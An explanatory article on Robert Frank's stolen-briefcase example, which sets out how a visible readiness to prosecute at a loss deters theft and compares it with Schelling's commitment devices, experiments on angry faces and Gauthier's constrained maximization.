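# Robert Frank's stolen briefcase: irrational readiness to prosecute as a deterrent

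## What is the stolen briefcase example, and why is a rational victim easy to rob?

The stolen briefcase is a thought experiment in economics about deterrence. A man would spend more than his briefcase is worth to see a thief punished, and thieves leave it alone because they know this about him. Robert H. Frank, an economist at Cornell University, presented the example in the preface to *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a book on how emotions such as anger, guilt and love can serve the material interests of the people who have them. It draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers on nuclear deterrence and moral philosophy have used the same structure, often to ask whether anyone can have good reason to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter.

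Frank argued against a view he found among biologists, psychologists and fellow economists, that people are fundamentally selfish and do best by being so. His reply starts from a paradox, quoted on W. W. Norton's page for *Passions Within Reasons* (1991): "in many situations the conscious pursuit of self-interest is incompatible with its attainment." The stolen briefcase is his first example of this paradox.

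### The game and its solution

In *Страсти в нашем разуме* (2024), the Russian edition of Frank's book, a man named Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith covets. If Smith steals it, Jones has to decide whether to press charges. If he does, he would get the briefcase back and Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but Jones would lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court.

Frank puts no figures on Smith's side. The argument needs only that Smith would like to have the briefcase and would rather go without it than go to jail. Let *g* stand for what the briefcase is worth to Smith and *j* for what the jail term would cost him, both greater than zero. The game then has three possible endings:

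| Ending | Jones | Smith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith leaves the briefcase alone | 0 | 0 |
| Smith steals it and Jones lets the matter drop | −$200 | +*g* |
| Smith steals it and Jones presses charges | −$300 | −*j* |

Smith moves first and Jones second, and both know everything in the table. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. Once the briefcase is gone, Jones can let the theft go and lose $200, or prosecute and lose $300 in total. If he cares only about his material interest, he lets it go. Smith can work this out too, so he compares +*g* with 0 and steals. Jones may warn him beforehand that he will go to court, but Smith has no reason to believe it.

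Prosecuting would leave Jones only $100 worse off than doing nothing, since he would lose $300 in wages but recover a $200 briefcase. That loss is enough to stop a purely self-interested Jones from prosecuting, and Smith steals the briefcase because he foresees this. If the day in court had cost Jones $190, he would have prosecuted, and Smith, foreseeing that, would have left the briefcase alone. If a stolen object is worth *v* and recovering it through the courts costs *k*, a self-interested owner's threat to prosecute is believable only when *k* is less than *v*. On these assumptions, a thief can take anything Jones owns that is worth less than a day of his time without fear of prosecution. A higher wage would raise *k* and so expose more of his property to theft.

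Frank then supposes that Jones is not entirely rational. A theft would make him so angry that he would willingly lose a day's earnings, or even a week's, to see justice done. If seeing Smith punished is worth *s* dollars to him, he prosecutes whenever −300 + *s* is greater than −200, or *s* is more than $100. At $300 a day, a five-day week's pay is $1,500, so *s* is far above that threshold. Smith foresees that Jones will press charges, compares −*j* with 0, and leaves the briefcase where it is.

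In money alone, the angry Jones finishes at $0 and the calculating Jones at −$200. The angry Jones is willing to take a larger loss than the calculating Jones would accept, but he loses nothing because the theft does not happen. A person disposed to press charges after a theft even at a net loss can be called a *committed victim*. Frank calls someone who always does whatever serves his material interest at that moment an *opportunist*. The committed victim's advantage depends on Smith knowing that he is committed. If Smith mistakes him for an opportunist and steals the briefcase, the committed victim goes to court and ends at −$300, which is worse than the opportunist's −$200.

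### Why Jones is about to leave town

Frank mentions in parentheses that Jones is about to move to a distant city. If Jones were staying, an economist could easily explain why he would prosecute at a loss. He might sensibly spend $300 over a $200 briefcase if news of the prosecution deterred later thefts, and even an opportunist could make that investment. Because Jones is leaving, he won't be around to benefit from the deterrence.

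Frank has a contrasting case in which the investment does make sense. A tax office can have good reason to spend $10,000 pursuing somebody who owes it $100, because the pursuit encourages many other people to pay. He thinks most cases of costly retaliation bring no such side benefit, and his main example is the Falklands War of 1982 between Britain and Argentina. Defending remote islands might once have discouraged attacks on more valuable parts of the British Empire, but by 1982 the empire had gone. For much less than the war cost, Frank reckons, Britain could have given every islander a castle in Scotland and a generous pension for life. (The example is less clean than the briefcase. Britain still had other territories and other potential adversaries, and a government might well have had its reputation in mind.)

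The distant city removes a condition that the economist Thomas Schelling had already identified. In the second edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that a person can pledge his reputation behind a threat only if there is continuity between the present issue and later ones. He suggests using that continuity by breaking one large threat into a series of small ones. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid over any misuse of funds, recipients may not believe it. If the donor instead cuts the aid a little for each small misuse, it can show on the first few occasions that it intends to continue.

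Even so, a reputation is harder to establish among calculating people than it looks. Suppose a chain store faces a series of would-be competitors, one in each town, and fighting a newcomer with a price war costs the store more than sharing the market would. If everyone knows this and knows how many towns there are, the store will not fight in the last town, because no later competitors remain to deter. Fighting in the town before it would then teach the last competitor nothing, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies all the way back to the first town. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the standard solution. They supposed that the competitors cannot quite rule out that the store likes to fight. A store that dislikes fighting then gains by starting an early price war, because backing down would reveal that dislike.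 If enough towns remain, even a slight doubt can keep competitors out for most of the game.

These models explain much tough behaviour without appealing to anger, but a calculating store becomes less tough as it nears the last town. Jones is about to leave, so he is like a store in its last town, with no later challengers to deter. The models also assume that competitors suspect some stores really do like to fight. If nobody could be a committed victim, an opportunist would gain nothing by pretending to be one.

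In *How Selfish Are People*, a review of Frank's book for the *Harvard Business Review*, Warsh (1989) applied the same distinction between repeated and single encounters to cooperation. He compared Frank with the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Axelrod found that Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, did very well when the same players kept meeting. Warsh points out that this is still calculation, and that by the same reasoning people should cheat a partner they don't expect to see again. Yet travellers tip in restaurants in cities they will never visit again. Frank built his theory for cases like this, and the briefcase theft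 is one because Jones is moving away.

### The commitment problem

Frank calls the difficulty that the opportunist Jones faces a *commitment problem*, in which a person would gain by binding themselves now to do something that will later be against their interest. His standard illustration, which comes from Schelling, involves a promise, whereas the briefcase example involves a threat. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep silent, but both of them can see that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Because the victim has no way to bind himself to his promise, the kidnapper reluctantly concludes that he must kill him.

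Schelling's remedy is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail. If the victim has done something he would not want known, he can confess it. If he has not, he can do something compromising in front of the kidnapper, whom Frank imagines taking a photograph. The victim will still dislike keeping quiet afterwards, but talking would now be worse for him. The compromising secret is a *commitment device*, meaning anything that binds a person to an act he will later dislike by removing the alternatives or making them worse. To *precommit* is to bind oneself in this way before the temptation to do otherwise arises. A sincere promise is not enough because, as an article in the magazine Prospect points out in explaining Frank's idea, people determined to resist a short-term temptation still have to convince others of their determination.

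The trust game, a standard laboratory exercise, has the same structure with lower stakes. One player can give money to a second, the experimenter doubles it, and the second decides how much, if any, to send back. A selfish second player keeps everything, so a first player who foresees this gives nothing, and both miss a gain they could have shared. In a 2021 blog post for Cambridge University Press, *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book*, Matthijs van Veelen, who studies the evolution of behaviour at the University of Amsterdam, uses the game to identify what all such cases have in common. Following through on a commitment leaves a person worse off when the time comes, but being committed still benefits them because of how others act when they expect them to follow through.

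Threats like Jones's take up a good part of Schelling's chapter on bargaining. Schelling distinguishes threats that a person has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. The person may still have an incentive to bind himself to such a threat, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Schelling briefly gives the example of a threat "to sue expensively for small damages", which is very nearly Jones's position. He says a person can make such a threat believable by staking his reputation on it, making a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs.

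The contract would work for Jones if the forfeit were large enough. Suppose he signs an agreement to pay a neighbour $150 if anyone steals his briefcase and he fails to press charges. Letting the theft go would then cost him $350, against $300 for going to court, so he would go to court, and Smith would not steal if he had seen the agreement. The table shows that any forfeit above $100 has this effect. But nobody draws up such contracts for everything he owns, and after a theft Jones and his neighbour might agree to tear the paper up.

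Frank proposes that anger serves the same purpose as the contract. A wronged person who does not get even has to go on living with the resentment, and Frank compares this kind of disposition to a tax on failing to act. Like the $150 forfeit, the tax discourages retreat without making it impossible. Under his *commitment model*, some behaviour that looks irrational comes from emotional dispositions that help to solve commitment problems. The same reasoning covers people whose dislike of unfair bargains lets them credibly walk away from a poor offer, and people whose guilt at cheating makes them attractive as partners. Schelling had also come close to this idea. He remarks that a threatener might pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, and adds that "this option is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." He then moves on to artificial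 devices, while Frank asks how truly revengeful people benefit from their temperament.

### What "rational" means here, and where the idea came from

Whether the committed victim counts as irrational depends on the definition of rationality, and Frank notes that there are almost as many definitions as people who have written about it. Many authors, including the game theorist John Harsanyi, call behaviour rational if it is an effective means to the person's ends, whatever those ends are. By that standard, even a murderous family feud can be rational if the families want revenge. So can the angry Jones, who values Smith's punishment at more than $100 and acts accordingly. Frank instead treats "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms, and says that the choice of definition makes no important difference.

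A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in 1989 that Frank alternates between accepting the economists' definition, and so defending irrational behaviour, and widening the definition by showing that it is rational to have nonrational responses. The complaint is fair about Frank's wording, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the briefcase example. By Frank's own definition, being disposed to prosecute is rational because it serves Jones's material interest, but actually prosecuting is irrational because it does not. The reviewer makes the same distinction when discussing nuclear retaliation, writing that "it is rational before the event to predispose ourselves to be irrational afterward."

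Frank did not claim to have discovered any of this. He writes in the preface that he first sketched the idea that an emotional disposition could be profitable in a paper he wrote in the winter of 1981, saw its potential only in 1984, and then believed for a time that it was new. He published a version of the argument in a sociology journal as *Shrewdly irrational* (1987). He had known from the start that he was building on Schelling's 1960 book, but not that Schelling had already outlined the same variation on it in a short 1978 paper, or that George Akerlof had set the idea out more clearly and fully in 1983. Jack Hirshleifer took it further in 1984, in a paper whose title calls the emotions guarantors of threats and promises. Frank also credits a 1985 paper by Amartya Sen on the benefits of narrowly irrational behaviour, and the philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986)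 reaches related conclusions about agents who dispose themselves to cooperate.

The briefcase story assumes that Smith knows what sort of man Jones is. A vengeful temper protects its owner only if other people can notice it in advance. Frank says that none of his predecessors had dealt with whether or how people can do this, and he thought this was where he could add something.

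## When does a readiness for costly revenge pay, and can others see it?

Frank argues that other people can detect a readiness for revenge because strong feelings show. He lists posture, breathing, vocal pitch, facial muscle tension and eye movements among the outward signs of anger. People take more care with anyone they think capable of such anger.

Frank describes a political rally in Berkeley where an Irish setter wandered through an excited crowd, picked out a young man who was sitting drugged and blank-faced on some steps, and urinated on his back. The young man did nothing. Frank points out that retaliation would not have helped him, since his shirt was already wet and he was unlikely to meet the dog again. His trouble was that even a dog could tell from his face that he would not react.

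Smith has a harder task than the dog because he has to judge, while Jones is still calm, how angry Jones would be after a theft. Smith will sometimes be wrong, and how often he is wrong determines whether a vengeful temper benefits Jones.

### How often the threat has to work

Suppose a thief is considering one attempt on the briefcase. Let *q* be the chance that he thinks better of it if Jones is a committed victim, and *m* the chance that he does so if Jones is an opportunist. A theft costs the committed victim $300 and the opportunist $200, so commitment pays when

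300(1 − *q*) < 200(1 − *m*), that is, when *q* > 1/3 + 2*m*/3.

If thieves always rob opportunists (*m* = 0), a committed victim has to deter more than one thief in three for commitment to pay. If half of all thieves leave even opportunists alone, perhaps because of good locks, the threshold rises to two thirds. At *m* = 90% it is about 93%. If thieves cannot tell the two types apart, *q* equals *m* and commitment never pays, because the committed victim suffers as many thefts as the opportunist and loses $100 more on each.

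If the case took Jones a whole week and cost him $1,500, then with *m* = 0 he would need to deter about 87% of thieves to come out ahead. So a readiness to spend heavily over a small loss pays only if it deters nearly all thieves.

The thief's calculation is more favourable to deterrence. Suppose the briefcase is worth $200 to Smith and 60 days in jail would cost him the equivalent of $6,000 (an assumed figure, since Frank gives none). If *p* is the chance that the owner prosecutes, stealing is worthwhile only while 200(1 − *p*) is greater than 6,000*p*, so a chance of about 3.2% is enough to deter him. A thief who cannot tell which owners would prosecute will therefore leave every briefcase alone as long as about one owner in thirty is committed to prosecuting. This also protects the opportunists, who have made no such commitment.

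A few committed victims could protect a whole neighbourhood in this way, but it is not clear why anyone should be one of them. When nobody steals, committed victims and their neighbours do equally well. If an occasional thief is too drunk or desperate to be deterred, the committed victims lose more than their neighbours. If less successful dispositions become rarer over time, the share of committed victims drifts down towards 3.2%, and below that level theft resumes.

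Economists have proved general results using models in which people act on whatever preferences they have, and material success determines which preferences spread. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, the behaviour that survives must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no one could do better materially by changing only their own conduct. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), they and Eddie Dekel showed that when people can observe one another's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient.

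So preferences that others can't see won't for long keep people doing things that regularly cost them money. But in the briefcase game, "nobody steals, and every owner would prosecute" is a Nash equilibrium, because an owner who is never robbed never has to pay to prosecute. This equilibrium is weak, since a few thefts by mistake are enough to start undermining it.

### Butterflies and fake tempers

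Committed victims therefore need to be recognisable, but opportunists gain by copying any mark that identifies them. An opportunist who merely looks vengeful deters the same thieves, and if one robs him anyway, he does not prosecute and so loses $200 instead of $300.

Frank compares this with mimicry among butterflies. The monarch tastes bad, and predators learn to avoid the markings on its wings. The viceroy has similar markings and gets the same protection without, as Frank understood it, having to produce the taste. If mimics could copy the markings perfectly, at once and at no cost, they would come to outnumber the real thing and predators would stop paying attention. So where a genuine trait and its imitation have existed side by side for a long time, Frank infers that perfect imitation must be slow or expensive. (His example has not aged well. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower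 reported that birds find viceroys about as distasteful as monarchs. Harmless hoverflies that look like wasps would serve him better.)

He also thinks that fakers will never disappear, because in a world without them nobody would bother to check. A later chapter of his book models this for honesty. Two partners earn $4 each if both are honest and $2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns $6 and the honest partner earns nothing. Checking a stranger's character costs $1. If a share *h* of the population is honest, an honest person who does not check expects to earn $4*h*, and one who checks and finds an honest partner earns $3. When more than 75% are honest, checking is not worth $1, so cheats earn $2 more than honest people on average and their share grows. Below 75%, honest people check and pair with each other for $3, while the cheats are left to pair with each other for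 $2 and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest.

Frank had published a formal model of this kind in 1987. Joseph Harrington criticised it in a comment in the *American Economic Review*, and Frank responded in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1989). Any such model has difficulty explaining how a rare trait first spreads. When almost nobody is honest, even an honest-looking stranger is probably a cheat, so the first honest people gain little from looking honest. This is less of a problem for threats than for promises, because a thief with much to lose will keep away if he even slightly suspects that the victim would take revenge.

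In a talk, *The Face Of Emotion* (2014), the psychologist Lawrence Ian Reed reviewed the evidence on how hard it is to fake an emotion. Deliberate and spontaneous expressions start from different pathways in the brain, so damage to one can leave the other working. Some facial muscles are also "reliable", meaning that fewer than 10 to 15% of people can move them at will without feeling the emotion, or hold them still while feeling it. In the discussion that followed, Hugo Mercier objected that most animal signals are involuntary, and one still has to explain why animals did not evolve to send false ones whenever that would benefit them. Reed expected an arms race between senders and receivers, in which a sign stays useful as long as it is right more often than not.

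The economist Jason Collins is more doubtful. In his admiring 2012 review, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, he notes that many psychopaths appear trustworthy and that emotions look easy to fake. If fakers fail mainly because people eventually find them out, he argues, then reputation explains what Frank attributes to visible emotion.

### Experiments on angry faces

Most of the experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a split of some money. The responder can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer is paying to punish, much as Jones does when he goes to court.

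In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat to reject an offer more effective. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people took part online, with $1 to divide. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a written demand for 50% or 70% of the money, along with a clip of a woman who looked angry or neutral. Proposers who faced the 70% demand offered more when she looked angry. Her expression made no difference to offers when the demand was 50%, which was believable anyway.

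The paper's abstract presents this as support for the view that angry expressions are honest signals. That goes too far, because the woman was an actress posing on instruction, and she never had an offer to reject. The experiment shows that people give way to an angry face even when the anger is fake.

Testing whether faces carry true information requires responders who make real decisions. In *Predictably Angry*, Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) photographed and filmed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them anything about the game. Each proposer then chose either to keep €7 and offer €2 or to keep €4 and offer €5. Of the 69 responders offered €2, 20 rejected it, while all 62 offered €5 accepted. Observers in Amsterdam then viewed pairs of responders who had received the low offer, one of whom had rejected it, and earned money for identifying the rejecter.

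Observers judging from photographs were right 54.8% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing and statistically unlikely to be luck. With short silent videos they were right 51.7% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. They did best with the rejecters who reacted most angrily to the low offer, identifying them from photographs about 62% of the time. But that group had only seven people, and the software had captured the reactions of just 25 responders, so the researchers had to estimate most responders' anger from the asymmetry of their faces. The journal version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports that observers do 10% better than random guessing, which again means about 55%.

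We can use the briefcase figures to judge whether that is good enough. Suppose a thief sees a committed victim and an opportunist side by side and robs the one he takes for the opportunist. If he is right a fraction *a* of the time, the committed victim expects to lose 300(1 − *a*) and the opportunist 200*a*, so commitment pays only if *a* is above 60%. At 54.8%, the committed victim loses about $136 on average and the opportunist about $110. At 62%, the committed victim loses $114 and the opportunist $124. On these numbers, when the thief judges from a stranger's photograph, only an exceptionally fierce vengeful temper pays for itself, and then barely.

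Judging strangers from photographs is a severe test, but people who live near Jones will have seen him dispute a bill or deal with a noisy neighbour. In *The nature of human altruism* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let some proposers see how their responder had treated earlier offers. Responders held out for more when they knew proposers would see their record. Even those with no record to protect turned down some low offers, so only some of the toughness was for show.

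Before the game, van Leeuwen and colleagues asked responders to act out several emotions. Those who later accepted the low offer looked just as angry when posing as those who rejected it. Posed anger therefore gave no clue to who would reject a low offer, even though it won higher offers from Reed's proposers. The best clue was that rejecters had less symmetrical faces, whereas Frank had in mind signs such as clenched jaws and flushed cheeks. Observers would have been right in 69% of cases if they had always chosen the less symmetrical face, but they made too little use of this clue.

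Newer findings conflict on whether a threatening face helps. In *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation*, Majidi and Borhani (2025) altered photographs of neutral faces to look more or less threatening and showed them to 50 students acting as proposers. The students offered less to the more threatening faces. In *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, proposers also offered less to angry or disgusted faces than to neutral ones, and they offered the most to happy faces.

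A plausible explanation is that anger has to be about something specific to have an effect. Reed's proposers saw an angry face next to a specific demand, whereas the students in the 2025 experiment saw people who looked menacing. Majidi and Borhani cite an earlier finding by Lelieveld and colleagues that anger about an offer draws concessions while anger at the person making it does not. If that is right, a generally hostile manner would do Jones little good, because Smith would have to believe that Jones would be furious about the theft of the briefcase.

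Some psychologists think that anger has a different function. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) propose that natural selection shaped the muscle movements of the anger face to make a person look physically stronger. Proposers might then give way because they feel intimidated, without forming any view about whether the responder will reject. Zhang (2018), in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, argues that the expression conveys both strength and a commitment to carry out threats. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* tests another theory, that anger serves to make an offender give more weight to the victim's welfare. That would be useful mainly between people who will go on dealing with each other, so it would help less with Jones, who is leaving town.

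### Associations for the prosecution of felons

People can also bind themselves to prosecute without being angry. In eighteenth-century England, victims brought most criminal prosecutions themselves and bore much of the cost, so prosecuting a small theft could cost the victim more than the theft had, as in Jones's case. Property owners responded by forming associations for the prosecution of felons. Members contributed to a common fund that paid to pursue and prosecute anyone who committed a crime against one of them.

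David Friedman, in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* (1995), interprets membership in a prosecution association as a way to precommit to prosecuting. Members had already paid, so the expense no longer gave them a reason to let a theft go. The associations also published their members' names in the local newspaper, so thieves could learn whom to avoid. If such a fund covered Jones's $300 cost of prosecuting, he would recover the briefcase at no loss, and would prosecute even if he were an opportunist. A thief could also check a printed list much more easily than he could judge someone's character from their face, although he still had to know who owned the property.

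Mark Koyama's *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (2012) describes these associations as clubs that combined a kind of insurance for members with deterrence that also benefited non-members. The same spillover protects opportunists when thieves cannot tell owners apart.

We do not know how much theft the associations prevented. Court records count people tried rather than thefts committed, and an effective association could have increased trials while reducing theft. The owners who joined probably had the most to steal, so a simple comparison with their neighbours would be misleading. The associations do show that many owners thought a public commitment to prosecute was worth paying for. They are weaker evidence for Frank's theory of anger, because people whose tempers already deterred thieves would have had less need to subscribe.

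### What a vengeful temper costs

The break-even calculation counts only thefts, but a man who flies into a rage over a briefcase probably does so over other things too. The social theorist Jon Elster has objected that people avoid those they know to be irascible, so irascible people may lose in company and trade whatever they win in quarrels. Jones wants thieves to avoid him, but not employers and friends, who can see his temper at least as well as Smith can. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, a proposer who can choose a partner will choose the one who rejects fewer offers. A vengeful temper is therefore most useful against people who cannot easily go elsewhere, or when the person who has it is known to be provoked only by real wrongs. Frank does not put a figure on the loss of company, which could easily exceed the $200 at stake in the example.

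Feuds are a worse danger. Frank opens his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who attacked each other for more than 35 years. On New Year's night in 1888, the Hatfields tried to end the feud by setting fire to the McCoys' farm and shooting the family as they ran out. They killed two of Randolph McCoy's children, but he escaped, and he and his relatives spent the following years trying to kill Hatfields. Either family could have stopped at any time by not retaliating for the latest attack.

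Both families were plainly committed to revenge, and each had every reason to know this about the other, yet neither was deterred. Anger deters only an opponent who is calm enough to weigh the consequences. The briefcase example works because Smith is calculating and has no grievance; he just wants the briefcase. If he were as hot-tempered as Jones and believed that Jones had wronged him first, the prospect of jail might not stop him, and being prosecuted would give him another reason for revenge.

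A similar problem appears in a model of conflict between states. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues consider a government that makes backing down harmful to itself, for instance by staking its reputation on a threat. If the harm would be large, even a government that cares little about the territory will fight for it. When some challengers can't be deterred, this leads to more wars than if the government had shown its resolve through costly preparations such as military exercises. If the harm would be small, extra wars occur because governments can bluff, so challengers test their threats, and some of those threats turn out to be real.

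To spread, a disposition has to benefit the person who has it, but it doesn't have to be good for people in general. In the trust game, a commitment to return money leaves both players better off. In the ultimatum game, a commitment to reject low offers only moves money from the proposer to the responder, and each rejection destroys the whole sum. An extortionist who wrecks any shop that refuses to pay him makes the total smaller and the division less equal, but he still collects more because shopkeepers know he would do it. Jones's anger protects his own property, but the same readiness to punish at a loss would serve him just as well if he were demanding someone else's.

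## How close is Gauthier's constrained maximization to Frank's idea?

Frank's argument covers promises as well as threats, and on promises it is close to Gauthier's. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) takes up a challenge from Thomas Hobbes's character the Foole, who grants that making agreements is sensible but asks why people should keep them when breaking them would benefit them more.

Gauthier answers by comparing two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always picks the act with the best expected result for himself. A *constrained maximizer* is disposed to cooperate with those he expects to cooperate, even where defecting would pay more, and he defects against everyone else. Let them play the prisoner's dilemma once, with partners they will never meet again. Defecting pays better, but if people can see one another's dispositions, two constrained maximizers will cooperate,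 while nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximizer. The constrained maximizers therefore do better, and a rational person who could choose a disposition would choose theirs. Gauthier infers that the cooperative acts which follow from this disposition are rational too. (His constrained maximizers cooperate only on fair terms, which he defines at length. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that the case for the disposition does not depend on that definition.)

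### How well people must read one another

Gauthier assumes that real people are *translucent* rather than transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. He then asks how accurate this reading must be for constrained maximization to be rational.

Let exploiting a partner pay 1 and being exploited pay 0, with *u″* for mutual cooperation and the smaller amount *u′* for mutual defection. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. In this section *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to spot him and is exploited. Everyone who neither cooperates nor exploits gets *u′*. The expected payoffs are then:

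- constrained maximizer: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- straightforward maximizer: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The first is larger when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses to straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited. If only one person in ten is, they must be more than 11 times as likely.

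The payoffs in Frank's model of honesty have the same proportions. But his honest people can choose whether to check a stranger, which keeps some cheats in the population, whereas Gauthier treats *p* and *q* as fixed. If *p*/*q* is 4, constrained maximizers do worse than unconstrained ones when they are less than a third of the population, and better when they are more. So if the more successful disposition spreads, one type eventually displaces the other.

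Frank's remark that his predecessors had neglected detection is a little unfair to Gauthier, who worked out how accurate the detection would have to be but did not explain how people would achieve it.

### Can strangers predict who will cooperate?

Frank tested this with the Cornell psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Some groups could promise to cooperate, though nobody could enforce a promise. Each person then chose in private and predicted what each partner would do. Two cooperators earned $2 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $3 while the cooperator got nothing.

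Participants cooperated about 74% of the time. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81% did, and of those they expected to defect, 57% did. Random guesses of cooperation would have been right about 74% of the time and random guesses of defection about 26%, so the predictions of defection were more than twice as accurate as chance. Overall, though, participants were right about 76% of the time, and always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time.

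Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) ran three more studies, pooled them with all the other replications they knew of, and confirmed that people predict these choices better than chance after a short meeting. Jeannette Brosig (2002) found that cooperative people, whose accuracy matters most to Gauthier, were somewhat better at it than others.

By a rough conversion, this accuracy falls well short of what Gauthier needs. If everyone who cooperated counts as a constrained maximizer and everyone who defected as a straightforward one, the 1993 participants recognised about 89% of the constrained maximizers and mistook about 60% of the straightforward ones for cooperators. Two constrained maximizers would then recognise each other about 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89), so *p*/*q* is about 0.79/0.60, or 1.3. The payoffs are again in the proportions 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so with 74% constrained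 maximizers the threshold is about 2.4. A constrained maximizer would expect about $1.43 per game and a straightforward one about $1.88. For constrained maximizers to earn more, defectors could fool people only about a third of the time.

These figures for *p* and *q* are only illustrative. A constrained maximizer who distrusts his partner also defects, so some of the people counted as straightforward maximizers were probably constrained ones. Still, the experiment supports Gauthier less than its better-than-chance result suggests. People can tell something about a stranger's intentions in half an hour, but probably not enough to make constraint profitable at these stakes.

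### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that Gauthier has assumed the hard part, which is that agents can fix their future conduct by adopting a disposition and can let others see that they have done so. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he calls this mistake the transparent disposition fallacy. Agents with those two abilities are playing a larger game that opens with a visible commitment, where cooperation is no surprise. In the original one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is still best. Gauthier's argument also requires that people who intend to defect can't successfully imitate the signs of a cooperative disposition.

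The best reply is to accept the point about the original game and argue that people's dispositions are visible to some extent. Gauthier claimed translucency rather than transparency, and he noted that constrained maximizers have good reason to become skilled at reading others. Frank's involuntary signs of emotion are a proposed mechanism, and the participants in 1993 revealed something about themselves even though they stood to gain by deceiving each other. But visibility is then a matter of degree, and among strangers it looks too low. We also can't assume that it will improve, since, as *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* observes, an evolutionary arms race between reading and deceiving need not end in a standoff, so the deceivers might win. Binmore's objection therefore seems right about brief dealings between strangers. It has less force among people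 who have known each other for years, although reputation could explain much of their cooperation.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a study of contracts between AI agents, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) explicitly assume that it is rational for an agent to keep a contract if it can commit itself to doing so, because others will then agree to deal with it.

### Different wants or a different rule

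Frank and Gauthier both justify a disposition by its effect on other people, who must be able to notice it. They differ on what the disposition is. Frank's Jones goes to court because he wants to see Smith punished. Frank counts only dollars in Jones's payoffs, whereas Gauthier's payoffs include everything a person cares about. By Gauthier's accounting, the angry Jones is a straightforward maximizer with an expensive taste for justice. Gauthier's version of Jones would have no such taste. He would rather lose $200 than $300, but he would go to court anyway because he chooses by a rule that requires it.

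Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, considers and rejects something close to Frank's solution. He imagines that you and I are farmers whose crops ripen a week apart, mine first. You will help me next week only if you expect me to help you the week after. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, which rules out future dealings between us, as Jones's distant city does in Frank's story. I also care nothing for you, so once you have helped me, returning the help would take effort and gain me nothing. You are a good judge of sincerity, so I cannot get your help with a false assurance.

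Gauthier admits that someone who cared about his neighbours, or about keeping his word, would do better here. But it still troubles him that a person who successfully acts on his best reasons should do worse than he might have. An imagined objector suggests that it is rational to make oneself irrational, by coming to believe falsely that one has good reason to return the help. Frank's position is similar, except that he relies on a feeling instead of a false belief. Gauthier replies that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the opportunities it opens up. On that view, returning the help is itself rational.

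The obvious worry about Gauthier's argument is that he infers that something is true from the fact that it would be useful. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) raises this worry about his earlier work and suggests a possible defence, which is that what is rational, unlike what is true, may depend on what is useful. Gauthier defends himself along similar lines in 1994. He says that a useful belief can be false because truth does not depend on how we form beliefs, but he denies that any comparable standard exists for single acts. Much of the dispute is about this denial, because those who think an act is rational only if it is the best one available at the time will say that there is such a standard.

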